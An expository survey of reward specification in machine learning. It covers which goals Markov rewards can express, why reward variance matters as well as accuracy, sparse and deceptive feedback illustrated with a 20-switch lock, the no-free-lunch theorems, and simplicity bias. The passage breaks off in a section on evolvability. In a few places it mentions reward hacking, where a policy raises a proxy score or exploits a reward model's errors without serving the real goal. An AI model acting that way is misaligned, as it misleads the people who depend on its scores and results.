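# Reward specification as a limit on learning: usable objectives, no-free-lunch theorems and sparse feedback

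## What a learner needs from its objective

Reward specification means choosing the score that a machine learning system is to improve. A system that learns by trial and selection makes an attempt, receives a score, changes so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely, and repeats. The score ties these changes to the task, so if every attempt scores the same, the system can repeat the process indefinitely without improving.

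The *objective* is whatever does the scoring, and its name varies by field. In simulated evolution, it is called the fitness function. A program copies candidate designs with random changes, and the copies with higher fitness supply the next generation. In supervised learning, where each training example comes with its right answer, the objective is a loss, a number that measures how far the system's output is from that answer. The loss usually varies smoothly with the system's internal numbers, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each one. Language models first learn to predict text this way, by comparing their predictions with the actual text at every word.

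In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives a number called the *reward*, without being given the right answer. Its current rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and one complete attempt at the task, such as a game or an answer to a question, is a *rollout*. The most common way to train language models on rewards is the *policy gradient*. The learner produces several rollouts, compares each reward with the average, and makes the actions in the better-than-average rollouts more likely. When all the rollouts earn the same reward, none is better than average, so the update is zero.

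Biological evolution fits the loop only loosely. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that it does not maximise a fixed quantity. Organisms have to meet a threshold of viability, which gives no gradient to follow, and much of life's variety comes from species moving into new niches where they avoid competition. The term "fitness function" is therefore most apt where a programmer has written one.

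For the loop to work, an objective has to meet three requirements. It must be defined, so that some attempts are in fact better than others. Someone must be able to measure it easily enough to do so many times. And it must be informative, meaning that scores differ among the attempts the learner is likely to make next. An objective can meet any two of these requirements and fail the third. Victory at chess is well defined and easy to check, but a beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster gets the same score each time. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives a similar list of what makes a task easy to train on: agreement about what a good solution is, fast checks, many checks at once, little noise, and a continuous reward that ranks solutions.

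### Which goals a reward can define

The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward, received over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. Two theorems make that dependence exact for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the learner's most recent experience (the present situation, the action and sometimes the next situation), not on how the learner got there. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume rewards of this kind.

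In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of situations and actions. For each type, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Their central counterexample needs only two situations and two actions. A learner alternates between a left room and a right room, each with a button A and a button B. Its task is to press a different button in each room. Two policies are acceptable: A on the left and B on the right (AB), or B on the left and A on the right (BA). Pressing A in both rooms (AA) or B in both (BB) is wrong. A designer might begin by giving a reward of 1 for A on the left and 1 for B on the right. AB then gets 2 per round trip, but BA gets 0,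 which is less than the 1 that each wrong policy gets.

No other choice of numbers works either. A Markov reward attaches one number to each of the four pairs of room and button. The learner visits the rooms on the same schedule whatever it presses, so if V is a policy's total reward,

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB),

because both sides add up the same four numbers with the same weights. If both acceptable policies scored above both wrong ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. The obstacle is that a Markov reward cannot make the worth of a press in one room depend on the press in the other.

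The same obstacle blocks the task "always go in the same direction" on a grid. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must itself be optimal, so a reward that makes always going north and always going east optimal also makes zigzagging between them optimal. A Markov reward also cannot make an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal way to play. It can always express a policy that takes one fixed action in each situation. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to do this with a reward of +1 for the desired action in each situation and −1 for anything else, but this requires already knowing the desired actions.

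These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm requires knowledge of the environment, and even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

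Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask the question from the other side: which preferences does a Markov reward capture? They start from preferences over histories, the full records of what a learner observes and does, and over gambles between histories. A Markov reward exists, they prove, if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four are the classical conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory:

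- Completeness: any two prospects are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse prospect, some gamble is exactly as good as any prospect in the middle.

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is new. Under this axiom, placing the same experience in front of two histories can shrink the preference gap between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, but cannot reverse it. The two-button task breaks the axiom because the designer prefers B on the right after A on the left, but A on the right after B on the left.

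Letting the reward depend on the past solves this problem. If the description of the situation includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for each change of button captures the task. More generally, the four classical axioms are enough to guarantee that a suitable reward exists if it may depend on the whole history, though computing it may require a complete record of the past. Many of the counterexamples therefore arise because the designer restricted what the reward could depend on, and a more detailed description of the situation removes them.

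Others resist that repair. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a constraint, such as maximising one quantity while keeping the expected value of another above a limit, can violate both independence and continuity. Mixing a forbidden plan with a safe option can make it permitted, which reverses the preference. Hamidi and Deacon think animal drives have this form, because body temperature and acidity have lethal limits and so act as constraints. They also argue that completeness fails for evolution as a whole, since there is no fact about whether grass or a grasshopper is the better solution. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals whose parts are incomparable.

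People may also disagree about what they want. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate on tasks where people disagree about the right answer, and that a reward based on people's judgements varies with who is judging. None of these difficulties arises for a proof that a computer can check or a game with a winner, where a reward of 1 for success defines the goal completely. But a learner may still be unable to learn from that reward. Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles of reward, defining the task and leaving "bread crumbs" that help a learner find its way, and their theorems cover only the first.

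### The cost of a score

A learner may need thousands or millions of scores, and the least expensive way to produce them is with a program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, calls such rewards *verifiable*. The program checks whether a final answer matches or whether software passes its tests, and it returns the same score every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost. This is especially useful because some tasks, such as a sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve, which Wei calls the "asymmetry of verification". A simple program can therefore grade a learner on problems that the learner finds hard.

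No program can check whether an answer is helpful or kind, so developers usually train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Each score then takes computing time, and the policy can find and exploit the model's mistakes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a halfway method, in which a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list, and the reward is a weighted combination of those yes-or-no verdicts. Asking people directly is more expensive still, so *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a high-quality reward model in place of human judges.

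Automatic checks can also take a lot of computing time. *RLVP*, a 2026 paper on combining penalties with outcome rewards, describes theorem-proving runs in which the GPUs sat nearly idle while a proof checker running on CPUs verified each step. The system needed more checkers, and adding training hardware would not have helped much. The number of scores a learner needs depends on how much it can learn from each one.

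### Rewards that teach nothing and rewards that teach the wrong thing

A reward can fail in two easily confused ways. It may be accurate but give nearly the same score to everything the learner currently does, so learning stalls. Or it may distinguish clearly between attempts but favour the wrong ones, which steers learning in the wrong direction. The second failure includes *reward hacking*, where a policy increases a measurable proxy for the goal without serving the goal itself.

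Razin and colleagues distinguish mathematically between two properties of a reward model used to train a language model. *Accuracy* is the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order. *Reward variance* measures how widely its scores spread over the answers the policy is likely to give, and it equals half the expected squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the size of the gaps between them. Abel and Ho (2026) observe in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents. Those preferences are enough to specify the goal, but a learner also needs the gaps between scores.

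The main theorem shows that, for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount, policy gradient needs a time at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Other things equal, cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is. A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, if the inaccurate one gives a much higher score to one good answer that the policy already produces sometimes. Variance also depends on the policy, because different policies produce different answers. A reward model that gives widely varying scores to one policy's answers may give nearly equal scores to another's. The proofs assume exact gradients, and the comparisons between reward models assume a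 simplified policy that stores a separate number for every possible answer.

The experiments drop those simplifications. Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, all on a common scale. One was built to be perfectly accurate but with compressed gaps between scores, which gave it a variance of 0.111. It raised the true reward much more slowly than reward models with higher variance, including one with a variance of 0.630 that ranked only 66 per cent of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Across the rewards they compared, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. For the first few passes, training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on the true reward. Accuracy mattered more in longer training,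 because under the imperfect models the true reward levelled off sooner and could decline. In a further experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise as much. The exact correlations matter less than the pattern, because the set of rewards was small and "true" here meant the stand-in for human judges.

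### A lock with twenty switches

The effect of feedback spacing can be calculated exactly for a lock with 20 switches, each either up or down, that opens at only one of its 2^20 = 1,048,576 settings. The learner knows nothing about the code and can only set the switches, pull the handle and read whatever feedback the lock gives.

Suppose first that the lock opens or stays shut and gives no other sign. A failed try rules out one setting and reveals nothing about the rest. A methodical searcher may need all 1,048,576 tries, and needs about half that many on average. This is a *needle-in-a-haystack* objective, in which one setting scores high and all the others score equally low. It is the extreme case of a *sparse* reward, one that is the same for nearly every attempt.

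If the lock also has a display showing how many switches are right, the searcher can try any setting, note the count, and then flip one switch at a time. If the count rises, the new position is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After the first try and 19 flips, the searcher knows 19 switches for certain and can work out the last from the count. The 21st try opens the lock, if an earlier one has not. The count is a *dense* reward, which often distinguishes better attempts from worse ones even when all of them fail.

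An intermediate display gives credit only for completed blocks. Suppose the switches are divided into four blocks of five, and the display shows how many blocks are entirely right. Getting a fourth switch right in a block doesn't change the count. The searcher can still take one block at a time, leave the other 15 switches alone, and try the block's 2^5 = 32 settings until one raises the count. Four blocks take at most 4 × 32 = 128 tries. This kind of feedback is *non-gradual*, meaning that it changes only after a large step.

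The same procedure works for blocks of ℓ switches whenever ℓ divides 20, and it takes at most (20/ℓ) × 2^ℓ tries.

| What the display credits | Largest step without credit | Tries that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Each switch | 1 switch | 21 |
| Blocks of 2 | 2 switches | 40 |
| Blocks of 4 | 4 switches | 80 |
| Blocks of 5 | 5 switches | 128 |
| Blocks of 10 | 10 switches | 2,048 |
| Only the full code | 20 switches | 1,048,576 |

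The number of tries a learner needs grows exponentially with the largest unrewarded step, and far more slowly with the length of the whole task. Doubling the lock from 20 switches to 40 raises the number of tries from 128 to 256 if the learner gets feedback on each block of five, and from about a million to about a trillion if it gets only pass-or-fail feedback on the whole lock.

Most learners are cruder than the methodical searcher, who keeps notes, but the same pattern holds for them. In *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, Doerr and Kelley (2023) study a minimal evolutionary algorithm that holds one setting, flips each switch with a small probability, and keeps the result unless it scores worse. They derive an exact formula for its expected time on the needle problem. For 20 switches and an average of one flip per try, the formula gives about 1.7 million tries, which is more than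 the number of settings because the algorithm keeps no record of what it has tried and can repeat itself. With credit for completed blocks, they report that the time for n switches grows as 2^ℓ × (n/ℓ), the lock's formula, times a modest logarithmic factor. If the blocks earn credit only from left to right, the time still grows essentially as 2^ℓ.

A flat stretch in the score slows the search even when it comes only near the solution. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) discusses a problem in which the score rises with each correct switch until only k are wrong, then stays flat until all are correct. For a fixed k, the same kind of algorithm needs time of order n^k, where n is the number of switches, so each additional uncredited switch multiplies the time by roughly n.

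A flat score gives a learner no direction, and a *deceptive* score leads it away from the solution. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) distinguishes plateaus, where the score stays level on the way to the solution, from gaps, where it has to fall before it rises. Suppose the display shows the number of *wrong* switches and jumps to its maximum only at the correct code. Apart from that jump, every improvement in the score leads towards the setting in which all 20 switches are wrong. From there, any change short of flipping all 20 at once lowers the score. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) calls this construction the Trap function and gives the evolutionary algorithm's expected time as of order s^s for s switches. For 20 switches that is about 10^26 tries, compared with a million for a searcher who ignores the display.

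Deceptive feedback differs from a reward for the wrong goal. The correct code on this lock still gets the top score, and only the scores along the way are misleading. They mislead only a learner that assumes higher is better. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* also tests a search method whose choices stay the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the scores, and that method took almost exactly as long on the Trap function as on the plain count of right switches. The display carries the same information in both cases, and only the fit between the score and the learner's assumptions differs. The no-free-lunch theorems turn this dependence on fit into a general result.

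## The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems state that if every possible objective is equally likely, all methods of learning or searching do equally well on average. David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, proved the theorem for supervised learning, where the learner has to predict the answers to new cases. He and William Macready then proved a counterpart for search, where a method tries points one at a time and looks for a high score. The name refers to the fact that a method that beats the average on some objectives must do worse than average on others.

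### Predicting unseen cases

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with a person who eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time, from the earlier mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 2^7 = 128 possible prediction rules, each of which gives a guess for every possible record so far. Every rule is always right in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and always wrong in the remaining one. A rule that expects more of the same therefore does as well across the eight histories as one that expects a change, because half of the histories that fit any record so far continue with a tasty bowl and half do not, so any guess is right in half of them.

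The same happens when the learner has to classify. Suppose bowls are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and the learner knows whether six of them are tasty. There are four ways to label the other two. Whichever labels the learner picks, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, state the general result that, with k possible labels, every algorithm has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on unseen inputs, whatever its training data. That is 1/2 for two labels and 9/10 for ten, the same as blind guessing. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* compares the setting to a function made by rolling a die once for each input, where knowing one roll doesn't help in guessing the next.

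Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measures *off-training-set error*, which counts only inputs outside the training examples, so a learner gets no credit for memorising. The theorem also requires a finite set of inputs and labels, a uniform average over all the functions that connect them, and a suitable measure of error, such as one that counts each answer as right or wrong. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert notes that squared error allows differences between algorithms. If a label is 0 or 1 with equal chance, a guess of 1/2 always has a squared error of 1/4, but a guess of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 1/2.

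### Searching for a high score

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) treats an objective as a function f that gives each point in a finite set a score from another finite set. Both sets are finite in any search on a digital computer. A search method is a rule for picking a new point based on the points tried so far and their scores. Its performance can be any quantity that depends only on those scores, such as the highest of the first ten, so running time does not count.

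Let d be a particular sequence of m scores, and let a₁ and a₂ be any two methods. The theorem is

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all possible functions f, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a reads the sequence d in its first m tries on f. In other words, every method reads each sequence of scores equally often across the whole set of functions.

The smallest interesting case has three points, called left, middle and right, each with a score of 0 or 1, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible functions. The label 001 stands for the function that has a 1 only on the right. A method gets two tries to find a 1.

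The method has no information before its first reading, so its first point must be the same for all eight functions. Whichever point it picks, four functions have a 0 there and four have a 1. The method may use this reading to choose its second point, but at either remaining point, two of the four functions that match the first reading have a 0 and two have a 1. Each of the four possible pairs of readings (0 then 0, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, and 1 then 1) therefore comes up for exactly two functions. Only 0 then 0 contains no 1, so every method finds a 1 in six of the eight functions, and its average best score is 3/4.

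The table compares a fixed method, which always tries left and then middle, with an adaptive one, which starts in the middle and goes right after a 0 or left after a 1.

| Function | Fixed method reads | Best score | Adaptive method reads | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
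| 101 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 3/4 | | 3/4 |

Wolpert and Macready's general proof repeats this step. After any set of readings, the functions that fit them divide equally among the possible scores at each untried point, so the choice of point does not affect the probability of each score. The result also holds for methods that choose at random among untried points.

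The argument fails for a method that tries the same point twice. A method that reads left both times finds a 1 in only four of the eight functions, so its average best score is 1/2. Wolpert and Macready therefore count only distinct points when they compare methods. Many practical algorithms revisit points, including the evolutionary algorithm on the 20-switch lock, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting violates the theorem's conditions. The theorem therefore still allows one general improvement, which is to record past tries and avoid repeating them.

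In the lecture slides *No Free Lunch*, Toussaint (2024) explains that mathematicians disagree about whether the theorem carries over from finite to continuous spaces, because it is unclear whether a distribution with completely unrelated scores at neighbouring points makes sense there. Gradient-based methods assume instead that the score and slope at one point predict the scores nearby.

### The match between a method and its problems

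The uniform average is a special case of a formula that holds for any distribution of problems. Let P(f) be the probability that f is the objective a method will face, and let R(a, f) be the performance of method a on f. Then

average performance of a = Σ P(f) × R(a, f),

where the sum runs over all functions. This is an inner product: it multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. One list describes only the method and the other describes only the world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a fuller version for the probability of each level of performance, and regards the formula as more basic than the theorems themselves.

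In the table, the fixed method fails on 000 and 001, so the formula gives it an average best score of 1 − P(000) − P(001). The adaptive method fails on 000 and 100, so its average is 1 − P(000) − P(100). The adaptive method's average is higher by P(001) − P(100), so the other six functions don't affect the comparison. The adaptive method does better if a lone 1 is more likely to be on the right than on the left, and the methods tie if the two positions are equally likely.

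Wolpert and Macready treat each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each function. A method does well when its arrow aligns closely with the arrow for the distribution of problems. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Years of research have produced algorithms that suit the kinds of maps researchers care about. In supervised learning, the match is between the learner's guesses and the probability of each function given the training data.

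Wolpert and Macready argue that the theorems matter even if real problems are not uniformly distributed, because a method's user has to know how the distribution departs from uniformity. In the table, knowing that P(001) and P(100) differ is no reason to choose either method unless one also knows which is larger. They support this with a further theorem, which shows that any two methods also tie on average over all possible *distributions* of problems, rather than over all problems.

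Averaged uniformly over all functions, a hill-climbing method is no better at finding high scores than a hill-descending one. Both methods repeatedly compare the points next to the current one, but the first moves to the highest-scoring point and the second to the lowest. Climbing works when points near a high-scoring point also tend to score high, and under a uniform average the untried neighbours of a high point are no better than those of a low one. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions…*, proves that all methods perform equally well if and only if, whatever the scores at the points already tried, each possible score is equally probable at every untried point. For a genetic algorithm, this condition would mean that two designs with 98 per cent of their genes in common were no more likely to have similar fitness than two designs that shared 2 per cent.

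The other comparison concerns *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. The user hides part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the hidden part. *Anti-cross-validation* keeps the one that makes the most. Both procedures are rules that turn data into predictions, so the supervised theorem applies to both. Wolpert concludes that anti-cross-validation wins on as many functions as it loses on, when wins and losses are weighted by their size, though it is hard to construct a function on which it wins. Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, use numerical examples to argue that this limit also matters in practice. Wolpert does not recommend anti-cross-validation, but he argues that scientists' confidence in testing on hidden data rests on an assumption about the world that hardly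 anyone disputes and nobody has managed to write down.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that cross-validation has a better defence than this. The theorem covers rules that take only data, but cross-validation also takes a list of candidates, and the user's assumptions enter through that list. They argue that the procedure should be required to do as well as possible with the candidates it has, and one can prove in learning theory that cross-validation does so and anti-cross-validation does not. Wolpert objects that such proofs usually count errors on all inputs, including those in the training data. The proofs also hold the true function fixed and average over possible data sets, whereas a user has one data set and does not know the function. He maintains that getting from one kind of result to the other always requires an assumption about P(f).

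Two methods that perform equally well on average can also differ in ways a user would care about. One might win by a wide margin on a few functions and lose narrowly on many. Wolpert and Macready construct a pair of search methods where one sometimes wins by a margin that the other never achieves. Wolpert speculates that this kind of asymmetry might eventually justify cross-validation, but he has no proof.

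### Sets of objectives on which every method ties

A user rarely cares about all possible functions, so it is useful to know which smaller sets have the same property. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley settled this in 2001 for sets whose members are all equally likely. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, restates their sharpened theorem. All non-repeating methods tie on every measure of performance if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, which means that for each function in the set, every function with the same scores in a different arrangement is also in the set.

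On three points with scores of 0 or 1, rearranging the scores never changes how many 1s there are. The eight functions therefore fall into four groups: 000 by itself, the three functions with one 1, the three with two, and 111 by itself. A closed set must include the whole of a group or none of it. That leaves 2^4 − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets, out of 2^8 − 1 = 255 non-empty sets altogether. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove the general formula. For n points and k possible scores, the number of closed sets is

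2^C(n + k − 1, n) − 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The total number of non-empty sets is 2^(k^n) − 1, which grows much faster. With four points and two scores, 31 of 65,535 sets are closed, and with eight points, 511 out of about 10^77.

This count is weak evidence about practice, because real problems are not drawn at random from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge this and offer a better argument. In most applications, some points are neighbours and others are not, and the scores of neighbours do not differ by the largest possible amount. Any such limit on steepness breaks closure, because some rearrangement of the scores puts the highest next to the lowest. A limit on the number of separate low points (or peaks) also breaks closure if it is below the largest number that a rearrangement can produce. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local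 Search* (2021) gives a condition on neighbouring points under which local search beats blind search.

Igel and Toussaint also extend the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All methods tie if and only if any two functions with the same scores in a different arrangement are equally likely. This agrees with the table, where the difference between the two methods was P(001) − P(100). If this condition fails, some method has an advantage on some measure, but the advantage may be very small, so Igel and Toussaint call it the possibility of a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

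A needle-in-a-haystack objective gives one point, the needle, a high score and all other points the same low score. The set of these objectives is closed under permutation, because rearranging the scores only moves the needle and the set already contains a function for every position. On three points, the set is 001, 010 and 100. So if the needle is equally likely to be at any of N points, no method can beat any other on average.

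The average number of tries is easy to work out. Until a method finds the needle, every reading is the same low score, so it has nothing to adapt to and in effect works through a list that it could have written in advance. The needle is equally likely to be in first, second or any later place on the list, and the average place is

(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2.

This is why the lock with no display takes about half a million tries on average, and no method of choosing the next setting can reduce that average. Igel and Toussaint give a more general formula for the average, (N + 1)/(n + 1), when n of the N points are solutions and every arrangement is equally likely. If 1,000 settings opened the lock, the average would fall to about 1,050 tries. Making solutions more common therefore reduces the average roughly in proportion, even without any other clue.

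### What follows from the theorems

No method is best on every objective. If one method beats another on some functions, it must do worse on others, and the gains and losses cancel over the full set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the main lesson holds without the uniform average. For any rule that takes only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. In a standard textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version that counts errors on all inputs, including those the learner has seen. If a learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is some task on which its expected error is above 1/4 but another learner makes no errors. Every learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some answers over others that fit the data equally well.

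Every objective on a finite set of points can still be solved, because a method that tries all the points will find the best one. For any such objective, some method finds the best point on the first try because it starts there. This is consistent with the needle result, because the half-million tries are an average over all the places where the code might be, and someone who has been told the code needs only one try.

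The theorems require a method to fail on some objectives, but those may all be objectives that never occur in practice. The fixed method in the table fails only on 000 and 001, so if neither ever came up, it would succeed every time in two tries.

The importance of the theorems therefore depends on how much weight the uniform average deserves. Rao and colleagues observed in 1995 that it describes a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that no learner does well there. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. A uniform distribution over its possible colours through time makes green just as likely as blue tomorrow. Wolpert agrees that algorithms differ in practice, and says that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool without believing in it. But he also holds that anyone who prefers an algorithm has to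 justify the distribution that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert makes the stronger claim, that all algorithms are equivalent, so he has to justify the uniform distribution. They also doubt that there is an objective probability distribution over all the situations a learner might face.

### Whether simplicity provides a free lunch

The best-developed proposal for a general inductive bias is a preference for simple answers. The usual measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of results.

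Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform distribution with one that gives more probability to functions with shorter programs. They prove that some algorithm then does better than chance on average, provided that the training data cover all but a fixed number of inputs and the set of inputs is large enough. They call this result "extremely weak" because they do not show how much better the algorithm does. They also concede that some non-uniform distributions are symmetrical enough that all algorithms still perform equally well.

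Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues make a broader and more empirical case in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024, first released in 2023). They argue that real data are simple, that neural networks favour simple answers, and that this match lets one kind of learner handle very different problems. They accept that nobody can learn from random data, and prove their own no-free-lunch theorem to show why. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier of limited size does appreciably better than chance on a large enough data set, because such a classifier would provide a short description of the labels. Random strings almost never have a short description, and at most one in 500 million can be shortened by 30 bits.

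Goldblum and colleagues first tested whether real labels are compressible. If a classifier gives the right label a probability p, that label can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct. Adding the bits for all the labels to the size of the classifier gives an upper limit on the complexity of the labels. They did this with simple networks on tabular datasets and with image networks on two standard collections of photographs. For most of the tabular datasets and for the photographs, the total was well below the size of a plain list of labels. This rules out, with extremely high confidence, that these labels came from a uniform distribution over all labellings.

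They then tested convolutional networks on data the networks were not designed for. These networks are built for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The researchers took tables from tasks such as predicting airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small convolutional networks on the resulting "images", which had no spatial structure. The networks still predicted well on new cases. A mathematical upper limit on their error, based only on how well they fitted the training data and how far they could be compressed, was close to their actual error. A bias towards simplicity is therefore enough to explain most of their success.

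To test language models, the researchers generated number sequences from short formulas using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest such formula. GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, assigned sequences probabilities that fell exponentially as their complexity rose. Larger versions of the model had a stronger bias towards simple sequences.

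GPT-3 might have picked up this preference from human writing, so they also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random internal numbers. It also produced repetitive sequences much more often than chance would, and training strengthened the tendency. This is good evidence that some of the preference comes from the network's design. The test used a narrow notion of simplicity, though, because it defined the complexity of a short sequence as the length of the block it repeated.

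Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the common inference that an expert has to choose a suitable learner for each problem. They calculate that if a program uses 20,000 examples withheld from training to choose among 100 million models, the chosen model's error on new data from the same source will, with 99 per cent probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the withheld examples. In an experiment, they combined a small image network, which did better on small data sets, with a large one, which did better on a large data set, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination performed well on both the small and the large data sets.

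Wolpert had answered the theoretical form of this argument in 2020, in response to Lattimore and Hutter. Such work, he writes, "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior", a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data. It then shows that some algorithms do better under that prior. This is consistent with the theorems, which leave open what happens once someone assumes a distribution. The same reply applies to the mathematics in Goldblum and colleagues, who do not claim an error in the proofs. They object to using the theorems as an argument against general-purpose learners.

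Researchers still disagree about whether experiments can justify the assumption. Goldblum and colleagues have shown that many data sets from different fields are simple in a way that suits neural networks. Wolpert would say that expecting the next data set to be similar assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which the theorems show cannot be proved without prior assumptions. This is David Hume's problem of induction, and it applies equally to every other scientific prediction. For someone deciding what to build, the experiments are more informative than the theorems. The main weakness of the experiments is selection, since researchers tend to collect and publish data sets they expect a learner to handle.

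Simplicity also helps less in search than in prediction. Streeter shows that it can break the tie between search methods. A list of scores for every possible 500-byte design would take about 2^4005 bits, but the program that computes them might take only tens of megabytes, so real objectives are highly compressible. He proves that if a set contains all the functions with programs below a certain length, and the limit is tight enough, the set isn't closed under permutation, because some function in it has more rearrangements than there are short programs. But he also notes that needle-in-a-haystack objectives are compressible, and every method still ties on those. The lock with no display is an example. A full table of its results has 1,048,576 entries, while a program that contains the 20-bit code and checks each setting against it is tiny. The objective is therefore extremely simple by this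 measure, but its simplicity doesn't help a searcher who has no information about the code.

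## Proofs about learners that improve by small steps

The no-free-lunch theorems cover every method and average over objectives. Other proofs show which objectives a particular kind of learner, usually one that improves by selection or by following a gradient, can reach in feasible time. "Feasible" conventionally means polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. If n is 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2^n is about 10^30.

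### What selection can reach

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats natural selection as a learning algorithm and asks how complex a mechanism it can produce. An organism has to respond to its conditions, such as which of n proteins are present. An ideal function f gives the best response, +1 or −1, to each combination x. The organism's genes encode another function r, and the performance of r is its correlation with f:

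Perf(r) = Σ f(x) × r(x) × D(x),

where D(x) is the probability of meeting combination x. This equals the share of right responses minus the share of wrong ones, so it is 1 for a perfect function and 0 for a coin flip.

In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and each variant meets a limited sample of conditions. A limited sample cannot reveal a very small gain, so the model has a tolerance t. If some variants beat the current function by at least t, selection picks one of them. Otherwise it picks a variant no more than t worse. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions *evolvable* if this process reliably gets close to any function in the class, from any starting point, with a polynomial number of variants, experiences and generations.

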